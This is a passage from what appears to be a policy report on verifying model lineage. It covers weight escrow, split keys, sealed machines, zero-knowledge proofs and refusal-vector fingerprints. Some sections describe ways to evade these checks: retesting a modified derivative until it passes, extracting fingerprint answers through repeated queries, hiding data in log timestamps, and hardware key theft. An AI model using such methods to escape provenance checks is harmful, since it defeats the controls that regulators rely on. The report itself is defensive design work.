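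The strongest argument for an international tester is that no state would have to accept its rival as judge. The tester would have American and Chinese members, and neither government could simply order the tester's staff to find a match or suppress one. It could also apply the same rules to Chinese complaints about American products and American complaints about Chinese products.

The Salisbury case suggests that an accused government may reject the finding anyway. Everyone else is probably easier to persuade. A regulator in Brazil or Indonesia, for example, might have to decide whether to keep a Chinese product on sale after an American accusation. It would have no access to the original model and no good reason to take either government's word, so an international result would be much better evidence than anything now available.

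An international body might also run a better test, because it could draw on a wider range of comparison models. The American centre can't count on Chinese companies to let it query their closed models extensively. A body that both countries had joined could ask both American and Chinese developers for this access.

### Why states may refuse to deposit

War on the Rocks describes an early attempt to limit nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* recounts that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, so inspections would have provided assurance, but they also offered opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, which most needed inspection.

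War on the Rocks applies the lesson to a bargain in which the United States and China could keep developing AI but would declare their large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them. If a lead in AI brings a lasting advantage, the leading country has little reason to accept even those terms. Compared with inspections that might reveal a secret, depositing its weights would be a much larger concession, because the custodian would hold the whole model.

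Even states that joined might not comply fully. Harack and colleagues note that countries have failed to report information consistently during major health emergencies, despite their obligations to the World Health Organization. They also distinguish between checking that what a state hands over is authentic and checking that it is complete. An international custodian could compare a deposited model with the developer's public service, but it would have much more trouble discovering a second model that a government had never registered.

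Sending a reference copy abroad might itself count as an export and require a licence. Under terms like those of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, keeping the copy in Virginia wouldn't avoid the problem, because an international body's foreign staff would need permission to use it. That letter's requirement has lapsed, but the deposited models would by definition be ones whose transfer somebody had restricted. If China adopts its draft ban on exporting certain AI tools, Chinese deposits could face the same obstacle.

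American export regulations already contain a licence exception for certain items the IAEA needs for safeguards or the OPCW needs for inspections. A treaty could oblige its members to create a similar exception for reference copies. Without one, each deposit would depend on a licensing authority that could delay it, attach conditions, or let the body have only an old version.

A licence for a fingerprint should be easier to get, because the file can't run anything. But if the government controlled access to the model as well as its weights, the body's foreign staff might need a licence to query the model while making the fingerprint, even if they could freely take the fingerprint home.

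### Staff, host and member governments

International staff remain citizens of their own countries, and their governments may ask them for favours. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that oversaw Iraq's disarmament in the 1990s, borrowed many of its experts from national governments. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. A lineage tester with copies of several countries' models would be a much more valuable target for spying.

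Harack and colleagues observe that human assessors, unlike an inspection computer, can't have their memories wiped. They suggest restrictions on assessors that range from a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI company to living and working in isolated premises. They regard the extreme version as unworkable in most cases. Assessors could also report just one bit for each judgement, so a government would learn only whether the other side had complied. For a lineage test, the report would be "match" or "no match", which would protect the original model well but give the accused almost nothing to challenge.

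A treaty could balance national loyalties instead of trying to eliminate them. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors watched every truck that left a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, as AMC Insights describes. Scher and colleagues want an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each monitored training run in writing. At a lineage laboratory, one tester from each side could run every case together. Each would watch for tampering by the other, but either could delay an unwelcome result by refusing to sign.

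The state that hosts the laboratory controls the land it stands on. Harack and colleagues point out that a host can seize a site by force even if foreign guards protect it like an embassy. The host can also decide which people and equipment may enter, and monitor the signals that leave. They think a neutral country would often be the best host.

Keeping model weights on neutral ground wouldn't stop other governments from trying to steal them. In April 2018, while the OPCW was dealing with the Salisbury samples, the Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with hacking equipment in a car beside the organisation's headquarters and expelled them. A single break-in at an international weight store could give the intruder the leading models of every country that kept copies there.

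Member governments could also block a finding after the scientists finish. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with checks that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This would protect an accused country from a hasty penalty, but it would also give its allies a chance to stop a justified one. The founding treaty could reduce the damage by letting the laboratory publish its results without a vote, so that governments would decide only how to respond.

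### Copies, fingerprints or forwarded queries

These difficulties affect some kinds of international registry more than others. The body could keep full copies of its members' models, keep only fingerprints, or keep neither and pass queries to whoever has the model. The table compares these three options, with entries inferred from the tests and the precedents.

| | Keeps copies | Keeps fingerprints | Forwards queries |
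|---|---|---|---|
| Material in the body's hands | Each member's deposited weights | Probes, expected answers and commitments | Recorded answers from suspects, and a log of replies |
| Can it screen a product alone? | Yes | Yes, until the probes leak or become outdated | No |
| Easiest way for a state to obstruct it | Deposit the wrong model, or none | Refuse to help make new probes | Give a false reply, or none |
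| Loss from a break-in | Several countries' models | Probes, which members can usually replace | Details of investigations |
| Export permission it might need | For the copy, and for foreign staff to use it | For staff to question the model | For each set of answers from the model |

**A body that keeps copies** could run every test that doesn't depend on the developer's training records, including ones researchers haven't invented yet. The equipment would be affordable, because forty models with a trillion weights each would take up 80 terabytes, and one set of chips could run them one at a time.

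Members would have to trust an international body permanently, even after leaving it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sketches an agreement that a state could leave in extraordinary circumstances. A state that left would want its weights back, but it could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Governments that expect their membership to end in a dispute will hesitate to deposit anything.

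**A body that keeps fingerprints** would have much less to lose. It could screen products for any member, including small countries without their own institute, and keep using a departed member's fingerprint as long as the probes worked. It would need to be present when a member made a fingerprint, or at least test the probes on unrelated models, because a government could register probes that match a rival's products.

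A shared registry also increases the number of accidental matches. Suppose it contains 40 unrelated controlled models and a tester compares one innocent product with all of them, with a false-positive rate of 1% each time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

To bring this down to about 1%, each comparison would need a false-positive rate of around 0.025%. When n trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so the body would need about 12,000 error-free trials on unrelated models to demonstrate such a rate. It would do better to treat the first match as a lead and then ask the member concerned to run its model on new probes.

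**A body that forwards queries** would require the least from its members. It would record the suspect product's answers, send them to each member with a controlled model, and collect the replies. No weights or fingerprints would leave the member states, so states that would refuse to deposit anything might still join. Nuclear forensics libraries work this way.

The body could detect some dishonest replies by adding queries with known answers. For example, it could fine-tune a model through a developer's public service, if the developer offers one, and send the fine-tuned model's answers to that developer's government under a code number. A reply of "no match" would then show that the government was lying or that its test didn't work. A government that lied only about a product it wanted to protect, and answered every other query honestly, would probably escape detection. False accusations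 would be easier to catch, because the body could require any government that reported a match to reveal its probes to two designated laboratories. The body couldn't investigate a denial this way, because a government that denies a match can keep its model and probes secret.

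## Escrow and ways to split keeping from testing

If a government keeps sole control of its model and denies that a product matches it, nobody else can check. The government could instead deposit the model with a third party, under rules that prevent any one person from opening it alone. Businesses already deposit software with third parties for release under agreed conditions, and patent offices rely on deposits of microorganisms.

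### Software escrow

Al Tamimi & Company's *Software escrow* explains that a software escrow agreement is usually between a supplier, a customer and an independent agent. The customer normally gets a version of the program that it can run but can't easily repair. The supplier deposits the program's human-readable source code with the agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes out of business.

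Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes the standard agreements of NCC, a large British escrow company. The supplier has 30 days to make the deposit. The agent can check just that the files are readable and free of viruses, or it can rebuild the whole program from them. NCC's escrow business, now called Escode, sends its report on a rebuild to all parties, and the customer can later use the report as instructions. Because programs change, the agent also asks for new deposits at intervals.

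The escrow agreement lists the events that trigger release of the code, typically insolvency or a serious failure to maintain the software. Escode also mentions the closure of an online service. The parties may disagree about whether such an event has happened. To handle this, they could adapt a clause that Chicago Title, an American title company, uses for deposits of money. Under that clause, the agent keeps the deposit until both parties sign a joint order or a court decides, and it may hand the money to the court in the meantime.

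Much of this would work for a model. A developer could deposit each major version, and the agent could load the weights and check that they run. The agreement could allow a test if the developer became insolvent, ignored an authorised request for 14 days, or disputed a match. NCC also offers a copyright agreement under which the deposit can serve as evidence in an infringement case, a purpose close to that of a lineage test.

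The release step in software escrow doesn't suit controlled models, because the customer receives a copy and keeps it. A tester who received a controlled model's weights would have the whole model permanently, and a court can't recall a copied file the way it can return money after a dispute. For a controlled model, release should therefore mean permission to run one test on a machine that the weights can't leave.

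Suppliers also rarely volunteer for escrow. Pinsent Masons finds them more willing when they have written software for one customer or expect large fees. No customer would be paying for lineage tests, so a government would probably have to require the deposit by law or as a condition of a licence.

### Deposits of microorganisms

A patent applicant must describe an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, but a written description of a new bacterium often can't do this. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, the applicant can deposit a sample with a recognised collection, and the patent office of every member state must accept that one deposit. About 50 collections are recognised.

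The collection checks that the organism is alive. It must store the organism for at least 30 years and for at least five years after the latest request for a sample, so a deposit that people still need doesn't expire. If the organism dies, the depositor can replace it but must sign a statement that the new sample is the same organism.

The depositor and anyone the depositor authorises can obtain samples. A patent office can request a sample for its own proceedings or certify that somebody else is entitled to one. The collection normally tells the depositor when it supplies a sample to anybody else.

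European patent rules go further in separating access from use. Until the office grants the patent, the applicant can restrict samples to an expert nominated by whoever requests them. The expert examines the organism and must not pass it on, so a competitor can learn about it without receiving it.

A model escrow could adopt the retention rule, the notice to the depositor and the use of an expert. But the patent system restricts access only temporarily, because it is meant to let others learn from the invention. A controlled model may have to stay secret for as long as it is dangerous, and a government might not trust a foreign expert's promise for that long.

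### Splitting the key

The custodian can encrypt the reference copy and divide the key among several holders. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a way to divide a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

Suppose the key to the file is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to open it. The custodian picks a straight line that equals 5 at x = 0, such as y = 5 + 3x, and gives each holder one point on it: (1, 8), (2, 11) or (3, 14). Any two holders can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the key. A holder with only one point can't tell which key is right, because many lines pass through that point and each gives a different key. Real schemes use a special arithmetic that makes every possible key equally likely to that holder. To require three holders, the custodian uses a parabola instead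 of a line.

If a thief has an independent chance p of stealing each holder's share in a year, the chance that they get at least k of the n shares is

P = Σ C(n,i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = k to n

The table uses the illustrative 2% annual risk for each holder and assumes that the thief already has the encrypted file.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the model in one year | In ten years |
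|---|---|---|
| One whole copy | 2.0% | 18% |
| Five whole copies | 9.6% | 64% |
| Key split 3-of-5, same shares throughout | 0.008% | 4.6% |
| Key split 3-of-5, new shares every year | 0.008% | 0.08% |

The ten-year figures differ so much because a patient thief can collect shares one at a time. Holders can prevent this by replacing their shares, without rebuilding the key, with new ones that can't be combined with the old ones.

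Splitting a key takes almost no storage, since each share can be as small as 32 bytes. But several holders could fail at once, particularly if they all use the same software. Three of them could also conspire to open the model. Suppose two holders come from an American bloc, two from a Chinese bloc and one from a neutral country. Neither bloc can open the model alone, but either can with the neutral holder's help. Requiring a share from each bloc would prevent this, but it would also give each bloc a veto.

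The scheme also protects the model only while it is encrypted. To run the model or compare its weights in the ordinary way, a machine has to decrypt them, and anyone who controls that machine can copy them. If the machine held the decrypted weights all year and had the same 2% risk as a single custodian, splitting the key would achieve almost nothing. If the holders decrypted the model on only four days a year and the risk were proportional to time, the machine would add a risk of about 0.02%. The actual risk could be higher, because a capable attacker would aim for those four days.

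### Sealed machines and jointly checked buildings

Sealed hardware is meant to protect the weights during those days. The machine runs only approved software, produces a signed statement of what it has loaded, and sits in an enclosure that detects tampering. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rival states could come to trust such machines.

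They expect existing commercial designs to fall short, because manufacturers plan for less determined attackers and rush to release new chips. The TEE.fail attack, which academic researchers described in October 2025, is good evidence for this. It used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers extracted secret keys that Intel processors use to prove their integrity, and took signing keys from software running in a protected area of an AMD server. They also showed that the attack could undermine NVIDIA's sealed computing.

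Rival governments also have to worry about weaknesses that the manufacturer deliberately hid in the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one made by each bloc to the same specification, and having the device lock itself if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. They give overhead rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost as an example of an acceptable increase, but they leave the engineering details for later.

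Inspecting the finished chips is harder for a reference copy than for some other uses because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a model. They propose detailed tests on about one device in every 1,000. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if somebody had tampered with 1,000 of them, but only a 0.1% chance if somebody had tampered with just one.

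A custodian that needed only 12 accelerators could buy 120, destructively inspect 108 chosen at random, and use the remaining 12. If the inspection were reliable, it would have a 90% chance of catching a single altered chip among the 120. At an assumed $40,000 each, the destroyed chips would cost about $4.3 million.

Harack and colleagues, the Oxford-led group, propose a data centre run by a neutral state or institution. Both rival parties would inspect the equipment and then monitor it, and nothing would enter or leave without the agreement of both. The equipment could use a key from each party to encrypt everything that left, so neither could read it alone. Each party might also have the right to wipe or destroy the memory if it feared an attack.

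Harack and colleagues think construction could plausibly begin immediately, but they know of no robust public solution to some security problems. For instance, cutting the centre off from outside networks would make leaks less likely but make it harder for each party's monitors to report back. Baker and colleagues list small, jointly secured computing clusters and tamper-proof server enclosures among the engineering problems that still need work. A lineage laboratory would need far less equipment than a centre that checked a country's whole AI industry, which should make inspection easier.

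A party that expected to lose could use the right to wipe the memory to stop the test. The centre should therefore keep encrypted copies of the inputs elsewhere, so that the parties can repeat the session, and record who ordered the wipe.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and encrypted comparison

Cryptography can sometimes make it unnecessary to decrypt the weights in front of anyone else. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A developer could use one to prove that the model behind its published commitment gives the fingerprint's expected answers. This would help a foreign tester who has those answers but can't inspect the model.

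Such proofs take a lot of computing. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang proved a complete run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. A check of Stemma's 40 questions in four rotations requires 160 answers, so proving them separately would take up to 40 hours. If the time grew in proportion to size, the same check on a trillion-weight model would take about four months on the same equipment. The developer could shorten this by sharing the work among several machines and fitting a number of short questions into one proof.

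The proof would show only that the committed model gives those answers. Someone would still have to confirm that the committed model is the one the developer actually uses.

If both the original and the suspect are secret, neither owner can do the calculation alone. They could use secure multiparty computation, in which they split their numbers into random-looking pieces and calculate with the pieces. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues used this method to run a 7-billion-weight version of Llama. Each new token took about five minutes, compared with the small fraction of a second a modern accelerator normally takes. At that speed, 160 one-token answers would take about 13 hours. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would need about 11 weeks.

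Comparing weights directly can take much less computation. Computing the cosine similarity between one layer of two Llama 2 7B models takes roughly 45 million multiplications for the main step, which is manageable even with this method. But the suspect model's owner could defeat that test by shuffling the hidden units. Comparing every unit's weights in one model with every unit's weights in the other would take about 500 billion multiplications, and the parties would then have to search for the best pairing. Encrypted comparison is therefore most practical for small fingerprints.

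### A fingerprint from the way a model refuses

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose a fingerprint small enough for this purpose. It measures how a model's internal state changes when the model receives a request it has learned to refuse:

1. The tester gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones.
2. At each layer, the tester averages the model's internal numbers for each set and subtracts one average from the other.
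3. The tester scales these differences to the same length and averages them across the middle layers.

The result is a single list of numbers called a refusal vector. To make one, the tester needs access to the model's internals, and about 500 requests are enough for a stable vector.

The vectors matched all 76 derivatives in the main test to the right family. Compressed models had a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.966, and merged ones between 0.669 and 0.785. Two models whose safety training somebody had deliberately broken still scored about 0.5. Among eight independently trained models, no pair scored above 0.031. Xu and Sheng haven't tested the method against someone who tries to change the vector.

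They also built and tested a shorter version for publication. The owner draws random dividing planes through the space of possible vectors and records which side of each plane the model's vector falls on. Each plane gives one bit, and related models should agree on most of the bits. With k planes, the similarity is

S = 1 − 2 × (number of differing bits) / k

Shortening the vector loses some information. With full vectors, a Llama model that its developer had pruned by removing many weights scored between 0.290 and 0.339 against its sibling models, well above any unrelated pair. With short vectors, its scores fell to between 0.078 and 0.156, while one unrelated pair reached 0.125. Xu and Sheng describe a 512-bit version, but the scores in this comparison all move in steps of 1/64, as they would with 128 bits. The 512-bit version might therefore separate the models better.

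The rest of the scheme is only a proposal. The owner would publish the short version with a zero-knowledge proof that this version came from the real weights. Xu and Sheng write in an appendix that they implement this proof, but elsewhere they call it a theoretical construct, and they report no proof times or sizes. At zkLLM's speed, proving 500 separate runs of a 13-billion-weight model could take about five days.

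They also suggest an escrow in which a trusted third party stores developers' fingerprints, makes the comparison during a dispute and issues a binding verdict. They acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure. The third party would keep the fingerprints, run the test and judge the result, so the arrangement would protect the weights without separating those jobs.

### How inspectors would compare nuclear warheads

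Arms-control scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector wants to know whether an object is a genuine warhead, but its owner refuses to reveal the design. A detailed radiation measurement would show whether the warhead is genuine, but it would also reveal too much about the design.

An information barrier is sealed equipment that measures an object and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. It can compare the measurement with a secret template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on prototypes that instead checked general properties, such as whether an object contained more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together, so that neither had to trust equipment the other had made alone.

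In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated a way to compare objects without ever recording the secret. They passed neutrons through test objects into detectors that form bubbles. If the genuine object would produce 600 bubbles at one position, the owner secretly loads that detector with 400 beforehand, so a matching object brings the total to 1,000. The owner loads the detectors at the other positions to reach the same total, so the inspector sees about 1,000 everywhere if the object matches. An object with a different shape or composition leaves an uneven pattern. The inspector chooses at random which loaded detectors to use with the genuine object and which with the questioned one, so the owner can't prepare a special set to hide a fake.

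No treaty is known to have used such a test on a warhead. The bubble method also relies on matching warheads, which should be almost identical. A derivative model differs from its parent, so comparing their weights in a similar way would reveal some of the differences. A lineage test therefore needs a barrier that calculates a score privately and reports whether the score passes a threshold.

Both tests work only if the template is genuine. If an owner passed off a dummy as the reference warhead, other dummies would then match it. A developer could similarly register the wrong model.

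### One test session from request to result

Suppose the American government believes that a foreign company's product is a fine-tuned copy of a controlled American model, and the company agrees to submit its weights. A neutral laboratory has an encrypted reference copy, and five people hold shares of the key. Nobody is known to have run such a session. This procedure is an inference from the designs above:

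1. The American institute names the model, the product and the reasons for its suspicion. The company can object, and three of the five keyholders must approve the request.
2. Both sides agree on the software, the comparison models and the threshold. The laboratory publishes a commitment to all of them before either model arrives.
3. The custodian and the company bring their weights on encrypted drives. The sealed machine reports what software it has loaded, and the keyholders then release the key to the reference copy.
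4. The machine checks the reference against its registered commitment, then tests it against a known derivative and several unrelated models. If it gets any of these wrong, the session stops.
5. The company releases its own key, and the machine compares the two sets of weights.
6. The screen shows either "match" or "no match".
7. The machine adds the request, the participants, the commitments and the result to a signed log.
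8. The machine erases its keys and memory, and both sides watch the staff destroy any drive that held decrypted weights.

The machine can compare the weights a few layers at a time without running either model, so one server might be enough. Reading and hashing two 2-terabyte files would take a little over an hour at one gigabyte per second. The human checks would probably take longer than the calculation.

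With the version of Zhu and colleagues' test that has an exact guarantee, the parties could set the threshold at p = 10^-6, or one false match in a million tests of independent models. They would need another rule for models that share an ancestor. If the American developer had started from published weights, the software should report a match only when the suspect model was clearly closer to the controlled model than to those weights.

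The machine could encrypt the full scores with a key from each side and store them with the log. The company could then challenge the result before an appeal judge, who could open the scores.

A sealed machine can't stop the parties from cheating by giving it the wrong inputs or misusing the result. The checks in the table cover the most likely tricks.

| Party | Possible trick | Check |
|---|---|---|
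| Requesting government | Asks for many tests and publicises only a match | The laboratory logs every request before the test |
| Original's developer | Registers a model copied from the suspect | The commitment must be older than the suspect |
| Suspect's owner | Submits a different model from the one it sells | The machine checks that the weights reproduce answers recorded from the product |
| Keyholders | Block requests that might embarrass their country | They must give reasons by a deadline, and an arbitrator can overrule them |
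| Software's author | Hides weights in the result or the log | Both sides inspect the code and fix the format of every output |
| Laboratory operator | Alters the machine between sessions | Both sides seal it and watch it |

Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide data in the last digits of a timestamp, where it would look like noise. To guard against this, the log could record times only to the nearest hour. One-word results are far too short for anyone to use them to smuggle out a model.

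A tester could also use the test itself to spy. Harack and colleagues give the example of a state using a secret evaluation to find out whether a rival's military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. A lineage tester who could choose any probes might try something similar. Harack and colleagues suggest randomly replacing parts of a secret test with open equivalents. If the result then changes sharply, the test may be doing something its owner hasn't declared.

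If the operator of a derivative model can request repeated tests, they could evade detection by changing the model slightly and retesting it until the result is "no match".

Repeated test results could also expose a fingerprint. Suppose an operator has recorded Stemma's 40 questions but doesn't know the expected answers, and has a model that scores just below the threshold. The operator can change the model's answer to one question and ask for a new test. If the result becomes "match", the new answer is the expected one. With four options per question, the operator would need at most 120 tests to learn all the expected answers. The laboratory could stop this by limiting the number of tests, refusing requests from a suspect's owner unless there is a good reason for them, and using new questions each time.

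### When the tester can only question the suspect

The company may refuse to submit its weights, and it could have an honest reason, since they are probably its most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach of procedure, or even presume that it indicates a violation. That presumption would be harsh on a company that had never signed the agreement, and refusal alone is weak evidence of descent.

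Without the weights, the tester has to question the product through ordinary customer accounts and record the replies. The session is then much simpler, because the laboratory compares a short list of replies with the expected answers. It needs to open the reference copy only to make new questions, which it can do on another day.

Encrypted comparison also becomes practical. With Stemma, the parties would check 160 replies for equality, which takes far less computation than running a model. The tester wouldn't learn the expected answers, and the custodian wouldn't learn which product the replies came from.

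But this evidence is weaker than a comparison of weights, because the operator might answer accounts it suspects of testing with a different model, and Stemma wrongly matches about 1% of unrelated models. A match found this way would mainly be a reason to request the weights again.

### Three ways to divide the work

The table compares three of the ways developers, institutes and escrow agents could combine these methods. Its entries are inferences from how the methods work.

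| | Developer keeps the model, institute tests | Institute keeps fingerprints, developer answers queries | Joint escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New places to steal the weights | None | None | The encrypted copy, and the test machine while it is open |
| Who chooses the questions | The institute | The institute, with the developer's help for new ones | Both sides, before the test |
| How outsiders check the original's answers | An inspector watches, or the developer supplies a proof | The institute watches when it makes the fingerprint | The sealed machine checks the weights against the commitment |
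| If the developer refuses or closes | Testing stops | Screening continues until the questions leak or become outdated | The keyholders can still open the model |
| Comparison of weights | Only with the developer's cooperation | No | Yes, if the suspect's owner submits its weights |

**If the developer keeps the model**, the institute sends it candidate questions and receives the scores. The institute chooses the final questions and the comparison models and doesn't tell the developer which product it suspects, so the developer can't shape the test to hurt a particular rival. The developer could still return false scores, so the institute needs either an inspector beside the machine, which is much cheaper at present, or a zero-knowledge proof.

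**If the institute keeps fingerprints**, it can screen products every day without asking anyone. It needs the developer only when it wants new questions or an accused company disputes a result. The developer could then obstruct the case, because it would know a dispute was under way. The institute could hide this by asking for new questions on a regular schedule, whether or not it needed them.

**With a joint escrow**, the developer can't block a test by itself, and the keyholders can't run one secretly unless enough of them conspire. Of the three options, only this one still allows weights to be compared after the developer has gone. It also costs the most, because somebody has to build and guard the sealed machine, test each deposit and keep five keyholders available for years. Unless the keyholders practise regularly with an unimportant model, they may discover during a dispute that one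 of them has retired and another has lost their share of the key.

An institute could use fingerprints for daily screening and use the escrowed copy only if the developer missed a deadline to respond. The developer would still have to deposit the copy while the company was solvent and cooperative, so it would accept the risk of an extra encrypted copy years before anyone knew whether that copy would be needed for a test.
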